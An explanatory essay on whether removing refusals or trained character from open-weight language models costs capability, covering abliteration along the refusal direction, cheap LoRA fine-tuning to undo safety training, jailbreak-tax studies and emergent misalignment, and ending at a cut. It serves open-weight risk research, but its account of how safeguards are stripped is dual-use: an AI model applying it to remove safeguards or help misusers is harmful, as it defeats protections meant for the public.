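# Does stripping a language model's values make it less capable?

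## Refusals, character and how they are removed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Most commercial models are trained to refuse requests that their developers judge harmful. A growing number are also trained to have a character, meaning traits and values, such as honesty, care for others and caution, that show across many kinds of conversation. Training stores refusal and character in the same billions of numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skill, and anyone with a copy of those numbers can alter them.

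Stripping a model means changing its weights so that its refusals or its character disappear. People do this often. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put the number of text models retrained to disable safeguards in the thousands. It is less clear whether a stripped model stays as good at everything else. Removing a model's values should do little damage if they are largely separate from its abilities, but it might also make the model worse at mathematics or coding if a well-trained character is part of how it reasons.

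### Weights, pre-training and post-training

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output was from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

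Training comes in two stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has no settled manner, so it can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a base model as able to play many characters, because predicting text includes predicting what the speakers in it would say. A model's persona is the character it enacts when it answers.

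Post-training then teaches the model to play one character, the helpful assistant, most of the time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model or, for mathematics and code, a simple check on whether the answer is right.

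According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models. Post-training can therefore improve a model's abilities as well as shape its behavior. A developer may teach a model to decline dangerous requests and to solve competition problems at the same stage, by similar methods, adjusting the same weights.

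### One request, handled two ways

Suppose that someone asks a model which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed.

A model with only a refusal habit may well decline a request that contains a phrase like "dangerous gas", whoever is asking. Refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model can learn to react to anything those requests have in common, including the innocent parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls these learned cues refusal triggers. The researchers extracted triggers from safety-trained models and gradually reworded them. The models refused less often as the wording moved away from that of the harmful training requests.

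*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its Claude models, works through the same question. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the message. Most would be curious or worried about safety, and the facts are easy to find, so Claude should probably name the chemical combinations to avoid and explain why. Claude should be more hesitant if asked for detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas at home. The same disposition makes Claude helpful in the first case and reluctant in the second, a distinction that a list of forbidden phrases would struggle to make.

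MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, define character as stable dispositions that shape, among other things, how an agent acts in ethically significant situations where the right choice is unclear. Their definition also covers the software around a model, such as its filters and standing instructions. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get that software, so stripping concerns the dispositions in the weights.

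The boundary between refusal and character is also changing. OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but switched methods for GPT-5, according to its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The newer method teaches a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, which leaves less of a plain refusal habit to remove.

### How developers train a character

Lambert's 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes character training as largely unexplored in published research, because the work goes on inside the leading companies. The training usually starts from a written document. Anthropic's first constitution, from 2022, was a list of principles that a model used to criticise and revise its own answers; the current one is a long essay that gives reasons for its principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which states how its finished models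 should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models turn the constitution into training material: conversations in which the principles come up, answers that follow them, and rankings of possible answers.

The steps are described in full only in academic work on much smaller models. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models eleven different characters, from humorous to malevolent. For each character they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model, instructed to embody those statements, answered a set of prompts, and the small model answered the same prompts as it normally would. Preference training then made the small model more likely to give the in-character answers and less likely to give its ordinary ones. Large developers can do this step by reinforcement learning, with another model scoring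 each answer against the principles. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the transcripts to teach it details that the original statements had left out.

Before this training, one of the models answered a question about where to buy steroids with "I can't help with that." Afterwards, the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger. Maiya and colleagues count all these replies as refusals and conclude that their method changes manner more than content. So the word "character" needs care, since in some experiments it means little more than a tone of voice and in others something much closer to a set of values.

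*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes starting earlier, during pre-training, by mixing short first-person moral reflections into the ordinary documents. A generator writes these reflections to fit a constitution. Post-training can then attach the assistant to a character the model has already learned.

Companies such as Anthropic, which have probably put the most work into character, keep the weights of their main models private. Outsiders cannot strip the values from these models without the weights, so most published evidence on stripping comes from models with shallower characters.

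### Open weights and cheap retraining

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers usually surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but Casper and colleagues point out that a person who runs a private copy can switch the filters off, and that the developer cannot take the copy back. When testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The only protection left in a downloaded model is what training put into the weights.

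Further training can remove a model's refusals and character. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as when a hospital adapts a general model to radiology. It costs a tiny fraction of what pre-training does, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes it cheaper still by leaving the original weights alone and training a small correction to them. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The product BA is the same size as W, but B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W, and training changes only those.

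The saving depends on the desired change being simple enough to fit into so few numbers, and changes in behaviour often are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team used this method to undo the safety training of a model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing.

### Activations and directions

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but it computes new activations for each text it processes. At every layer, the activations for each fragment of text are a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, so they can talk about directions in that space.

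To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Real activations have thousands of numbers. In a simplified example with three, the averages might be (2, 5, 1) with the trait and (2, 1, 1) without it. The difference, (0, 4, 0), is the trait's direction. How far a new activation extends in that direction indicates how strongly the trait is present. Adding some of the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, tends to strengthen the trait.

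Lu and colleagues applied this to whole characters. They instructed three models to play 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and jester, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the usual assistant, with fantastical characters at the far end. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. In the one case where they could compare a finished model with its base model, the main directions were nearly identical, which suggests that post-training selects a character from a range already formed in pre-training. Refusal seems to have a direction too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) summarises earlier research that traced refusal in chat models to a single direction, now known as the refusal direction.

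### How models lose their values

Stripping a model's values changes its weights, whereas a cleverly worded prompt can get past the model's refusals without changing the model for the next user. Researchers have studied three forms of stripping.

Abliteration edits a model's weights, without retraining, so that the refusal direction or a similar signal no longer has an effect. Because the edit targets only refusal, the rest of the model's behavior should in principle survive, and a model that now answers the question about gases may still add a warning. How cleanly this works probably depends on the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal and found that the training method changes how the model computes refusal internally.

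An uncensored fine-tune is a model that someone has retrained on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The style and quality of those examples also affect the model, so a lower score afterwards might come from mediocre training data rather than the lost refusals. Developers make their own versions that help without refusing, called helpful-only models, usually for internal testing. These benefit from the developer's data and expertise.

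In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in general, even on subjects the examples never touched. Askell and colleagues worry about a milder version. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where that did the person no good, it might generalise to being the kind of entity that protects itself first. Emergent misalignment complicates any measurement of ability because it changes the model's character. A model may score low because it can no longer solve the problem, or because its new persona gives wrong answers.

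### Measuring what is lost

Capability loss is the number of percentage points by which a model's score on harmless tasks falls after stripping. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly before and 67% after has a capability loss of 3 points. The scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most of the research uses the same few.

| Test | What it measures | Form |
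|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | Four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, harder | Up to ten options and more reasoning |
| GSM8K | Basic mathematics | Grade-school word problems that take several steps |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | A US contest paper of 15 problems with whole-number answers |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
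| HumanEval | Writing code | 164 short Python functions, checked by running them |
| MBPP | Writing code | Nearly 1,000 basic Python tasks, checked by running them |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Requests with checkable conditions, such as a word limit |

Small differences on these tests can mean very little. One problem is worth almost 7 points on a single AIME paper and 0.6 on HumanEval. A model that answers nearly everything on GSM8K could lose some ability with little change in its score. More broadly, benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice because they miss the complexity of real tasks, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap. A stripped model might keep all its scores and still do worse on a long task.

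### Why a cost would matter

If stripping a model's values made it much less capable, the values in open-weight models would deter misuse even though anyone can remove them, because a person who wanted help with something harmful would have to choose between a capable model that refuses and a compliant one that is not much use. Developers could then publish weights with more confidence. If stripping a model barely reduces its capability, trained values restrain only the people who leave them in place, and developers have to decide whether to publish based on the worst that someone could do with the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already argues that worst-case assessment has to cover the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, because people can tamper with open models after release.

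The answer also affects how far to trust such assessments, because a tester who damages a model while stripping it will underestimate what a more skilful person could get it to do.

A measurable loss of capability would also not be enough to deter misuse. A stripped model that drops 2 or 3 points may still be far better than any other model that would comply with its user's requests. Stripped models circulate as freely as the originals, so a would-be misuser can choose the best one available, and the loss that matters is the smallest anyone has achieved.

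## What it would mean for values to be bound up with capability

The claim that a model's values are bound up with its abilities could mean that the two use some of the same weights, that removing the values tends to cause damage elsewhere, or that the model performs well only while it enacts a certain persona. The strongest version is that nobody, however skilful, could remove the values without making the model less capable. Only this version is entanglement in the full sense, and it is easy to mistake evidence for the weaker ones as evidence for it.

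### Overlap, collateral damage and persona

Removing a model's values need not make it less capable, even if the same weights affect both. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its skill is a + b while its tendency to refuse is a − b. If a is 3 and b is 1, skill is 4 and refusal is 2. Setting both weights to 2 keeps skill at 4 and reduces refusal to 0. Real models have billions of weights and far more complicated sums, which probably gives someone editing them more room to find such a combination.

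Collateral damage is also possible in the same toy model. Lowering a from 3 to 1 and leaving b alone brings refusal to 0, but it also cuts skill from 4 to 2. The loss comes from a clumsy edit that someone who understood the model better would have avoided. Refusal and skill would be entangled only if they depended on the weights in the same way, for example if both were equal to a + b. Then any edit that brought refusal to 0 would also bring skill to 0.

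Persona dependence is harder to illustrate with arithmetic. Some characters a model learns in pre-training are presumably bad at mathematics, because some people in the training text were. If stripping the model's values makes it act like a careless character instead of a careful tutor, its score may fall even though it could still solve the problems. But the model has probably also learned characters who are both competent and unscrupulous, such as a skilled fraudster, and it might perform just as well when enacting one of them. Persona dependence amounts to entanglement only if every persona that performs well also has the values.

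Preserving a model's values can also limit its skill. A developer who wants to fine-tune a model for a new job without weakening its refusals may restrict the changes that training can make. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested one such method on four small models. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy on science questions by 8 or 9 points, but raised another model's accuracy on school mathematics by about 6 points. These figures measure how preserving safety during further training affects capability, not the effect of removing it.

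### The smallest possible loss

A test for entanglement has to cover every possible edit, including those that nobody has tried. Let r be the share of the behaviour that an edit must remove, such as 90% of refusals. Among all the edits that remove at least that share, take the one that does the least harm to the model's score on harmless tasks:

L(r) = the minimum of (original score − edited score), over all edits that remove at least a share r of the behaviour.

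Values are entangled with capability, at that level of removal, if L(r) is clearly above zero.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and has an accuracy of 80%. Edits A and B each cut its refusal rate to 5%, removing about 95% of the refusals, but accuracy falls to 79% after edit A and to 62% after edit B. Each loss is only an upper bound on L(r), the smallest loss possible when removing a share r of the refusals. Edit B puts that bound at 18 points, so someone who had seen only that edit might conclude that refusal and ability were deeply connected. Edit A lowers the bound to 1 point.

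One edit that removes a model's values with little loss of capability is enough to refute entanglement, but no number of edits that cause large losses can prove it. The strongest evidence for entanglement would be many skilled people trying different methods and all finding the same minimum loss, ideally with an explanation of why it can't be reduced further.

The result may also depend on r. Removing 90% of refusals might barely reduce capability, while removing the last few might take much heavier editing. Researchers can count refusals, but r is difficult to measure for traits like honesty or care for others, which show in many different situations. An edit that changed only a model's tone could seem to remove such a value without reducing capability, when the value was still in place.

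The answer also depends on how much retraining still counts as editing the same model. With unlimited money, someone could throw the weights away and train a new model without the values, which would reveal nothing about the old one. Even modest retraining can hide a loss. Suppose the original model scores 80% in mathematics, and the stripped model scores 81% after extra mathematics training. If the original would have reached 85% with the same training, stripping has lowered the score by 4 points. A researcher testing whether values support ability needs the comparison with 85%, although a misuser would care only about the 81%.

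### Losses that retraining repairs

A loss of capability should not count if a little more training would repair it, because anyone who can edit a model can also retrain it. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen material, shows that apparent losses can be easy to repair. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made two open-weight models forget material such as scientific abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems. They then briefly fine-tuned the models on no more data than they had tried to remove.

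Xu and colleagues compared scores before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a brief retraining. They call forgetting catastrophic if the model also gets much worse on material it should have kept, and reversible if retraining brings the score on the forgotten material nearly back to its original level. In a single round of unlearning, one model's accuracy on the target material fell from 78.9%, but with two of the six main methods, retraining brought it back to about 77%. After repeated rounds, some methods caused a collapse on everything, which brief retraining fully reversed. Under harsher settings, brief retraining could not repair the collapse. They also found that small changes near a model's output can sharply lower its scores while leaving its internal representations largely intact.

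Those experiments removed knowledge rather than values, but the same check would work on a model stripped of its values. If a little ordinary training in mathematics and coding brought edit B's model from 62% back to 79%, most of its 18-point loss would have come from careless editing.

The repair counts as part of the edit, so the repaired model must still meet the removal threshold. Retraining can bring back what the edit removed as well as the lost skill. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated data revived knowledge that a model had apparently forgotten. If every repair that restored a stripped model's skill also restored its refusals, that would be good evidence for entanglement.

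### Persistence

Persistence is how hard values are to remove, regardless of how much capability the model loses in the process. Removing them could take a lot of work yet leave capability intact, or take little work yet greatly reduce it.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, describes a training method that limited the drop in refusals after abliteration to 10% at most, against 70–80% for ordinary models. This result measures how well refusals persist, not how much skill a model would lose if someone managed to remove them. Young also compared older and newer models and found that how hard refusals seemed to remove depended on the models, the method and the effort allowed, so one failed attempt is weak evidence even of persistence.

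Persistence can look like entanglement in practice, because people edit more heavily when a behaviour is hard to remove, and heavier edits do more damage. More time and better methods should help to tell the two apart, because they should reduce a capability loss that comes from persistence but not one that comes from entanglement.

### What a misuser gains

A misuser wants correct answers to harmful requests, so a model's usefulness to them depends on both willingness and competence. A simple measure multiplies the share of harmful requests that the model answers by the share of those answers that are right. Here are the three versions of the invented model:

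| Version | Harmful requests answered | Accuracy | Usefulness to a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstripped | 5% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Edit A | 95% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Edit B | 95% | 62% | 0.59 |

Edit B lowers the model's accuracy by 18 points but still makes it about 15 times as useful to the misuser as the original. Accuracy would have to fall to about 4% to cancel out the misuser's gain. The misuser could have avoided the 18-point loss by using Edit A.

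A loss like edit B's matters much more on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and it decides only once whether to help. If mistakes at each step are independent, the original succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts, edit B's model in 0.8% and edit A's in 9%. Edit B's model is now only about one and a half times as useful as the original, while edit A's is still about 17 times as useful. A loss that seems trivial on a benchmark of short questions could therefore protect against some kinds of misuse, as long as nobody finds edit A.

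Researchers already combine willingness and competence in this way. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scores a refusal as 0 and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. Souly and colleagues were responding to studies that counted any non-refusal as a success. One claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, and supported the claim with a cut-off answer that appeared to contain real instructions. Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

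Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compare open-weight models before and after stripping, using a product of willingness and competence much like the one in the table. They measure willingness with open-ended dangerous requests, and competence with a multiple-choice test on related subjects. They know of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous. Their shortcut assumes that a model that does well on the multiple-choice test would also do well on the open-ended requests. The product can also overrate a broken model. A useless model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% right, so if it complied with 95% of requests it would score 0.24, six times the score of the unstripped model in the table.

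### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Judging the quality of an answer to a harmful question takes expertise, and researchers usually have no unrestricted version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

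They first measured how well ordinary models answered school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions. Then they made the models refuse those subjects, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning them on examples of refusal. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the refusals it already had and reworded the mathematics so that it sounded dangerous, replacing "1 + 1" with something like "1 bomb + 1 bomb". To check that the strange wording was not itself the problem, they wrote a second version about unicorns and potions and kept only the questions that the model got right in that form. Finally, they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and scored only the replies that were not refusals. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

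jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, originally got 93.9% of the school problems right. The tax ranged from nothing to 91%, depending on the jailbreak. A tax of 91% means that accuracy fell to about 8%. The largest drop came from a jailbreak in which a second model repeatedly rewrote the request. A plain instruction to answer the questions after all had no effect on accuracy, and further training that reversed the refusals had little effect. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tax reached 26%.

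The tax varied this much even though the model, refusals and questions stayed the same, so losing the refusals can't have caused it. Nikolić and colleagues also conclude that the tax is not inherent. But they had only just added most of these refusals, with an instruction or a short round of fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a character that a developer has built up through long training.

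A jailbreak's effect on accuracy also may not carry over to a model with edited weights. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on a model whose safety training had already been removed, and used the same jailbreaks to put harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. Neither test had refusals to overcome, yet the jailbreaks that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to produce worse answers, because the prompts themselves confused the model. Someone who has edited a model's weights can ask the question without a jailbreak prompt. But an edit affects every answer, including harmless ones, so it can do damage that a jailbreak would not.

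Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its original accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The more text a jailbreak added to the question, the more accuracy the models tended to lose. Most of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% under one automated attack that did not alter the question. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The results may differ because of the ciphers, which more capable models decode better.

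Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, so a tester who used only one would probably have overestimated the damage.

### What can distort the measurements

Chance alone can produce differences of 1 or 2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n right-or-wrong questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so a model that scores 90% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The difference between two such models' overall scores has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way at 95% confidence. On HumanEval, which is much shorter, the margin is nearly 8 points for models that score about 85%. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which reduces the margin when they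 tend to miss the same questions, as a model and its stripped copy usually will. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the margin on GSM8K shrinks to about 1.6 points.

Noise also makes the smallest loss look smaller than it is. Suppose a researcher tries twenty edits, each of which truly lowers the model's score by 2 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 1.5 points. On average, the best of the twenty will seem to raise the score by almost a point. The researcher should test that edit again on new questions.

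If a grader counts refusals as wrong answers, an unstripped model that refuses some harmless biology questions will get a score that understates its knowledge. Stripping may then seem to leave capability unchanged or even improve it. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this by checking which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, even if it would have written a refusal. Nikolić and colleagues instead score only the questions that a model answers. This can also distort the results, because some of their jailbreaks worked on fewer than 20% of the questions, and those may have been unusually easy or hard.

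The form of an answer can also mislead evaluators. If a stripped model becomes more long-winded, a length limit may cut it off before it reaches its conclusion, and the grader will mark the answer wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to answer science questions with a single letter also answered safety questions with single characters. An automated judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, which would make a broken model look willing to answer harmful questions.

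Many people run downloaded models in quantised form, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounding can lower a model's scores by itself, so a fair test compares the original and the stripped model at the same precision. Rounding may also undo part of the edit that stripped the values. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which quantisation restored knowledge that unlearning seemed to have erased.

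Finally, easy tests can hide damage. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, jailbroken models lost an average of 12% of their accuracy on a biology test that relies mostly on recall, but 21.8% on a set of GPQA questions that need much more reasoning. In a preliminary trial on a task where the model had to act over several steps, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues call the link with reasoning suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, and Nikolić and colleagues found no steady rise in the loss of accuracy as mathematics problems became harder. Both teams studied prompts rather than edited weights.

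## What removing refusals alone costs in capability

Researchers measure how much a model's abilities depend on its refusals by removing the refusals and testing the model again. Abliteration suits this better than retraining because it adds no new examples, so any change in scores must come from the edit. On ordinary chat models, the best edits have removed nearly all refusals while lowering scores by about a point, but clumsier edits have lowered them by more than 20. Losses seem larger on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and it is still unclear why.

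### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each one a direction in the activations that controlled refusal. When they erased this direction, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the model refused harmless requests too. The second test matters because a model may also stop refusing if it is too badly damaged to write sensible answers of any kind. A direction that can also turn refusal on probably has something specific to do with refusal.

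Abliteration makes the change permanent by editing the weights that produce the activations:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Here W is a table of weights and r is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. The product rᵀW measures how much W contributes along that direction. Multiplying r by this product gives a table the same size as W, and subtracting that table from W leaves weights that contribute nothing in the refusal direction.

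In the earlier three-number example, the direction was (0, 4, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) when scaled to length 1. The activation (2, 5, 1) has a component of 5 in that direction, so the edit turns it into (2, 0, 1). In a real activation, the edit removes one direction out of several thousand, which is a reason to expect little damage.

The example also shows how the edit could cause damage. It changes the average activation without the trait from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 1) as well. If the model used the middle value for something other than refusal, that information is lost. Young notes that the refusal direction in real models does contain part of the average harmless activation, and that some later methods try to protect this part.

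*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, describes the general capability loss in the first experiments, from 2024, as negligible. Some scores did fall, however. Two models, including a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, had results outside the 99% confidence intervals around their original scores. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, dropped consistently across the edited models. This drop may reflect a change in behavior rather than a loss of knowledge, because many of the questions invite the model to agree with a myth, and a model less inclined to refuse harmful requests might also be less inclined to challenge false premises.

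Researchers still disagree about whether a single direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) point out that models refuse for different reasons, in different domains and in different styles, which a single direction doesn't easily explain. The number of directions matters for how much capability a model is likely to lose, because each further direction an editor removes takes away more of the model. But Young reports that Joad and colleagues also found that steering along their different refusal directions gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. If the directions work like a single control, an editor might not need to remove them all.

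### Simple edits and an optimised one

The results vary a great deal with the way the edit is made. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four publicly available methods on 16 models with roughly 7 to 15 billion weights. Scores from before and after the edit exist for three of the models and three of the methods. Two of those methods make one quick edit. The other runs an automated search through many candidate edits, looking for one that removes refusals while changing the model's other output as little as possible. GSM8K accuracy came out as follows:

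| Model | Original | First simple edit | Second simple edit | Optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 43.6% | 44.4% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 47.6% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 52.1% |

The simple edits lowered the average by 0.13 and 0.28 points, and the optimised edit lowered it by 7.81. Most of the 7.81-point drop comes from Yi-1.5 9B, which lost 18.81 points under the optimised edit and gained 1.51 under one of the simple ones. These are the largest drop and the largest gain that Young reports. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance, but the drop is too large for that. The optimised edit lowered scores on the other two tests only slightly, by an average of 0.78 points on MMLU and 0.56 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

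Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle mathematics may overlap with the parts that handle refusal. The Yi-1.5 results only partly support this. If those parts overlapped in Yi-1.5, the simple edits should have damaged its arithmetic too, unless they removed fewer refusals. They may have left most refusals in place, but the main results give refusal counts only for the optimised method, which left Yi-1.5 refusing 25 of 100 harmful requests. Without an arithmetic score and a refusal count for the same edited model, the comparison can't show how much capability is lost for a given amount of refusal removal.

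Two scoring details also make the figures less certain. The GSM8K grader accepted an answer only if it appeared in the expected form, so an edit that changed how the model formatted its answers could lower its score without affecting its arithmetic. Young counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" or "illegal", which also appear in answers that comply but add a warning. On a separate set of 900 answers, phrase-counting classed 72.2% as compliant, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% that way. The edited models had therefore probably lost more of their refusals than the counts suggest.

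Young compared eight models that received the optimised edit, and those whose output changed most also tended to keep the most refusals. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights changed far more than DeepSeek 7B but still refused 42 of 100 requests, while DeepSeek refused 16. This kind of edit apparently suits some models and not others, so a large capability loss in one model may reflect a poor match between model and method.

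### Forty-two edited models

A later study by Young (2026) measured refusals and capability on the same edited models. It covered ten models of 4 to 32 billion weights, in five pairs of an older and a newer release. Young applied four methods to each of the eight larger models and five to each of the two smaller ones, which gave 42 edited models. A separate model labelled the answers to 972 harmful prompts that had not been used to choose the edits. Each model also took five capability tests: MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, IFEval, HumanEval and MBPP.

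The average change over the five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. A single score has a standard error of 0.7 to 3.9 points, so Young treats changes of 1 or 2 points as noise. Averages can hide a bigger fall on one test. OLMo 2 32B lost 13.2 points on MBPP after one edit, which lowered its five-test average by only 2.6 points. Only one other score among the 42 models changed by more than 8 points, also a fall on MBPP. Writing code may be more fragile than the other skills, or MBPP may be a stricter test, since a program with one mistake usually fails.

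Some of these losses are small because the edits didn't work very well, so they reveal little about how much capability a model loses when its refusals are removed. The ten original models refused 80.2% of the harmful prompts on average, according to the judge, and the edited ones refused 31.5%. Ten of the 42 edited models still refused more than half the prompts, and one refused 90.1% after the edit, compared with 89.3% before.

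The informative cases are the eleven edited models, made from six of the ten originals, that refused fewer than 10% of the prompts. Their average losses, like those of the other models in the group, were at most 4.2 points. The clearest example is Google's Gemma 4 31B, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before editing and 0.6% after one of the methods. That method removed more than 99% of the model's refusals, with a loss of at most 4.2 points on the five tests.

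The same model also had the worst loss in the study. Its design rescales the output of each layer, which restores part of the refusal direction after the edit. Young tried a variant of one method that corrected for this and lowered the model's refusals from about 40% to about 20%, but the model's average score fell by 21.4 points. Scores on the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP fell by 53.0 and 33.6 points, while IFEval and MMLU-Pro each fell by about 10. Those four losses account for almost all of the average drop, so the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, must have changed by less than a point. Testing on GSM8K alone would have missed the damage to the model's programming ability.

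A different method reduced the same model's refusals to 0.6% with far less damage, so removing refusals can't by itself account for the 21.4-point loss. On OLMo 2 32B, the corrected variant lowered capability by 8.1 points, mostly on the two coding tests. The uncorrected version had already reduced that model's refusals to 3.6%, so the correction had little room to lower them further.

### Edits that other people had published

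Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, based on five of the same originals. Four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same model. One version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit, and one version of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. All four had average scores within 1 point of those of their original models.

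These are the strongest results against entanglement for refusals alone. The two original models had refused 89.9% and 84.1% of the prompts, so the published versions had lost at least 98% of their refusals. These two models can therefore lose that many refusals with a drop of about 1 point or less, as far as the five tests can detect. Young chose the four for their low refusal rates rather than their high scores, so lucky scores are less likely to explain the result.

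Young's results suggest that a single research project will often overstate how much capability a model loses when its refusals are removed. Young limited every method to the same amount of search and ran each search only once on the larger models. On the two smallest models, Young repeated the search from a different random start, and the share of harmful prompts that the edited models refused changed by a median of 9.4 points, and by 25.2 points in one case. Someone who can run the search many times and keep the best result will do better than a single run suggests.

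A model that refuses less often still gives some answers that are of no use to a misuser. Among the larger edited models, a classifier judged 75.1% of the answers that were not refusals to be harmful, so about a quarter complied in some harmless or evasive way. Young also cites earlier work in which removing a single direction raised a model's unsafe compliance on security tasks from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on those tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study, abliterated coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, and their success rate depended on their size. Abliteration makes a model use its abilities on requests it would have refused, but it seems to add very little to those abilities.

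### Why the first word is a poor warning sign

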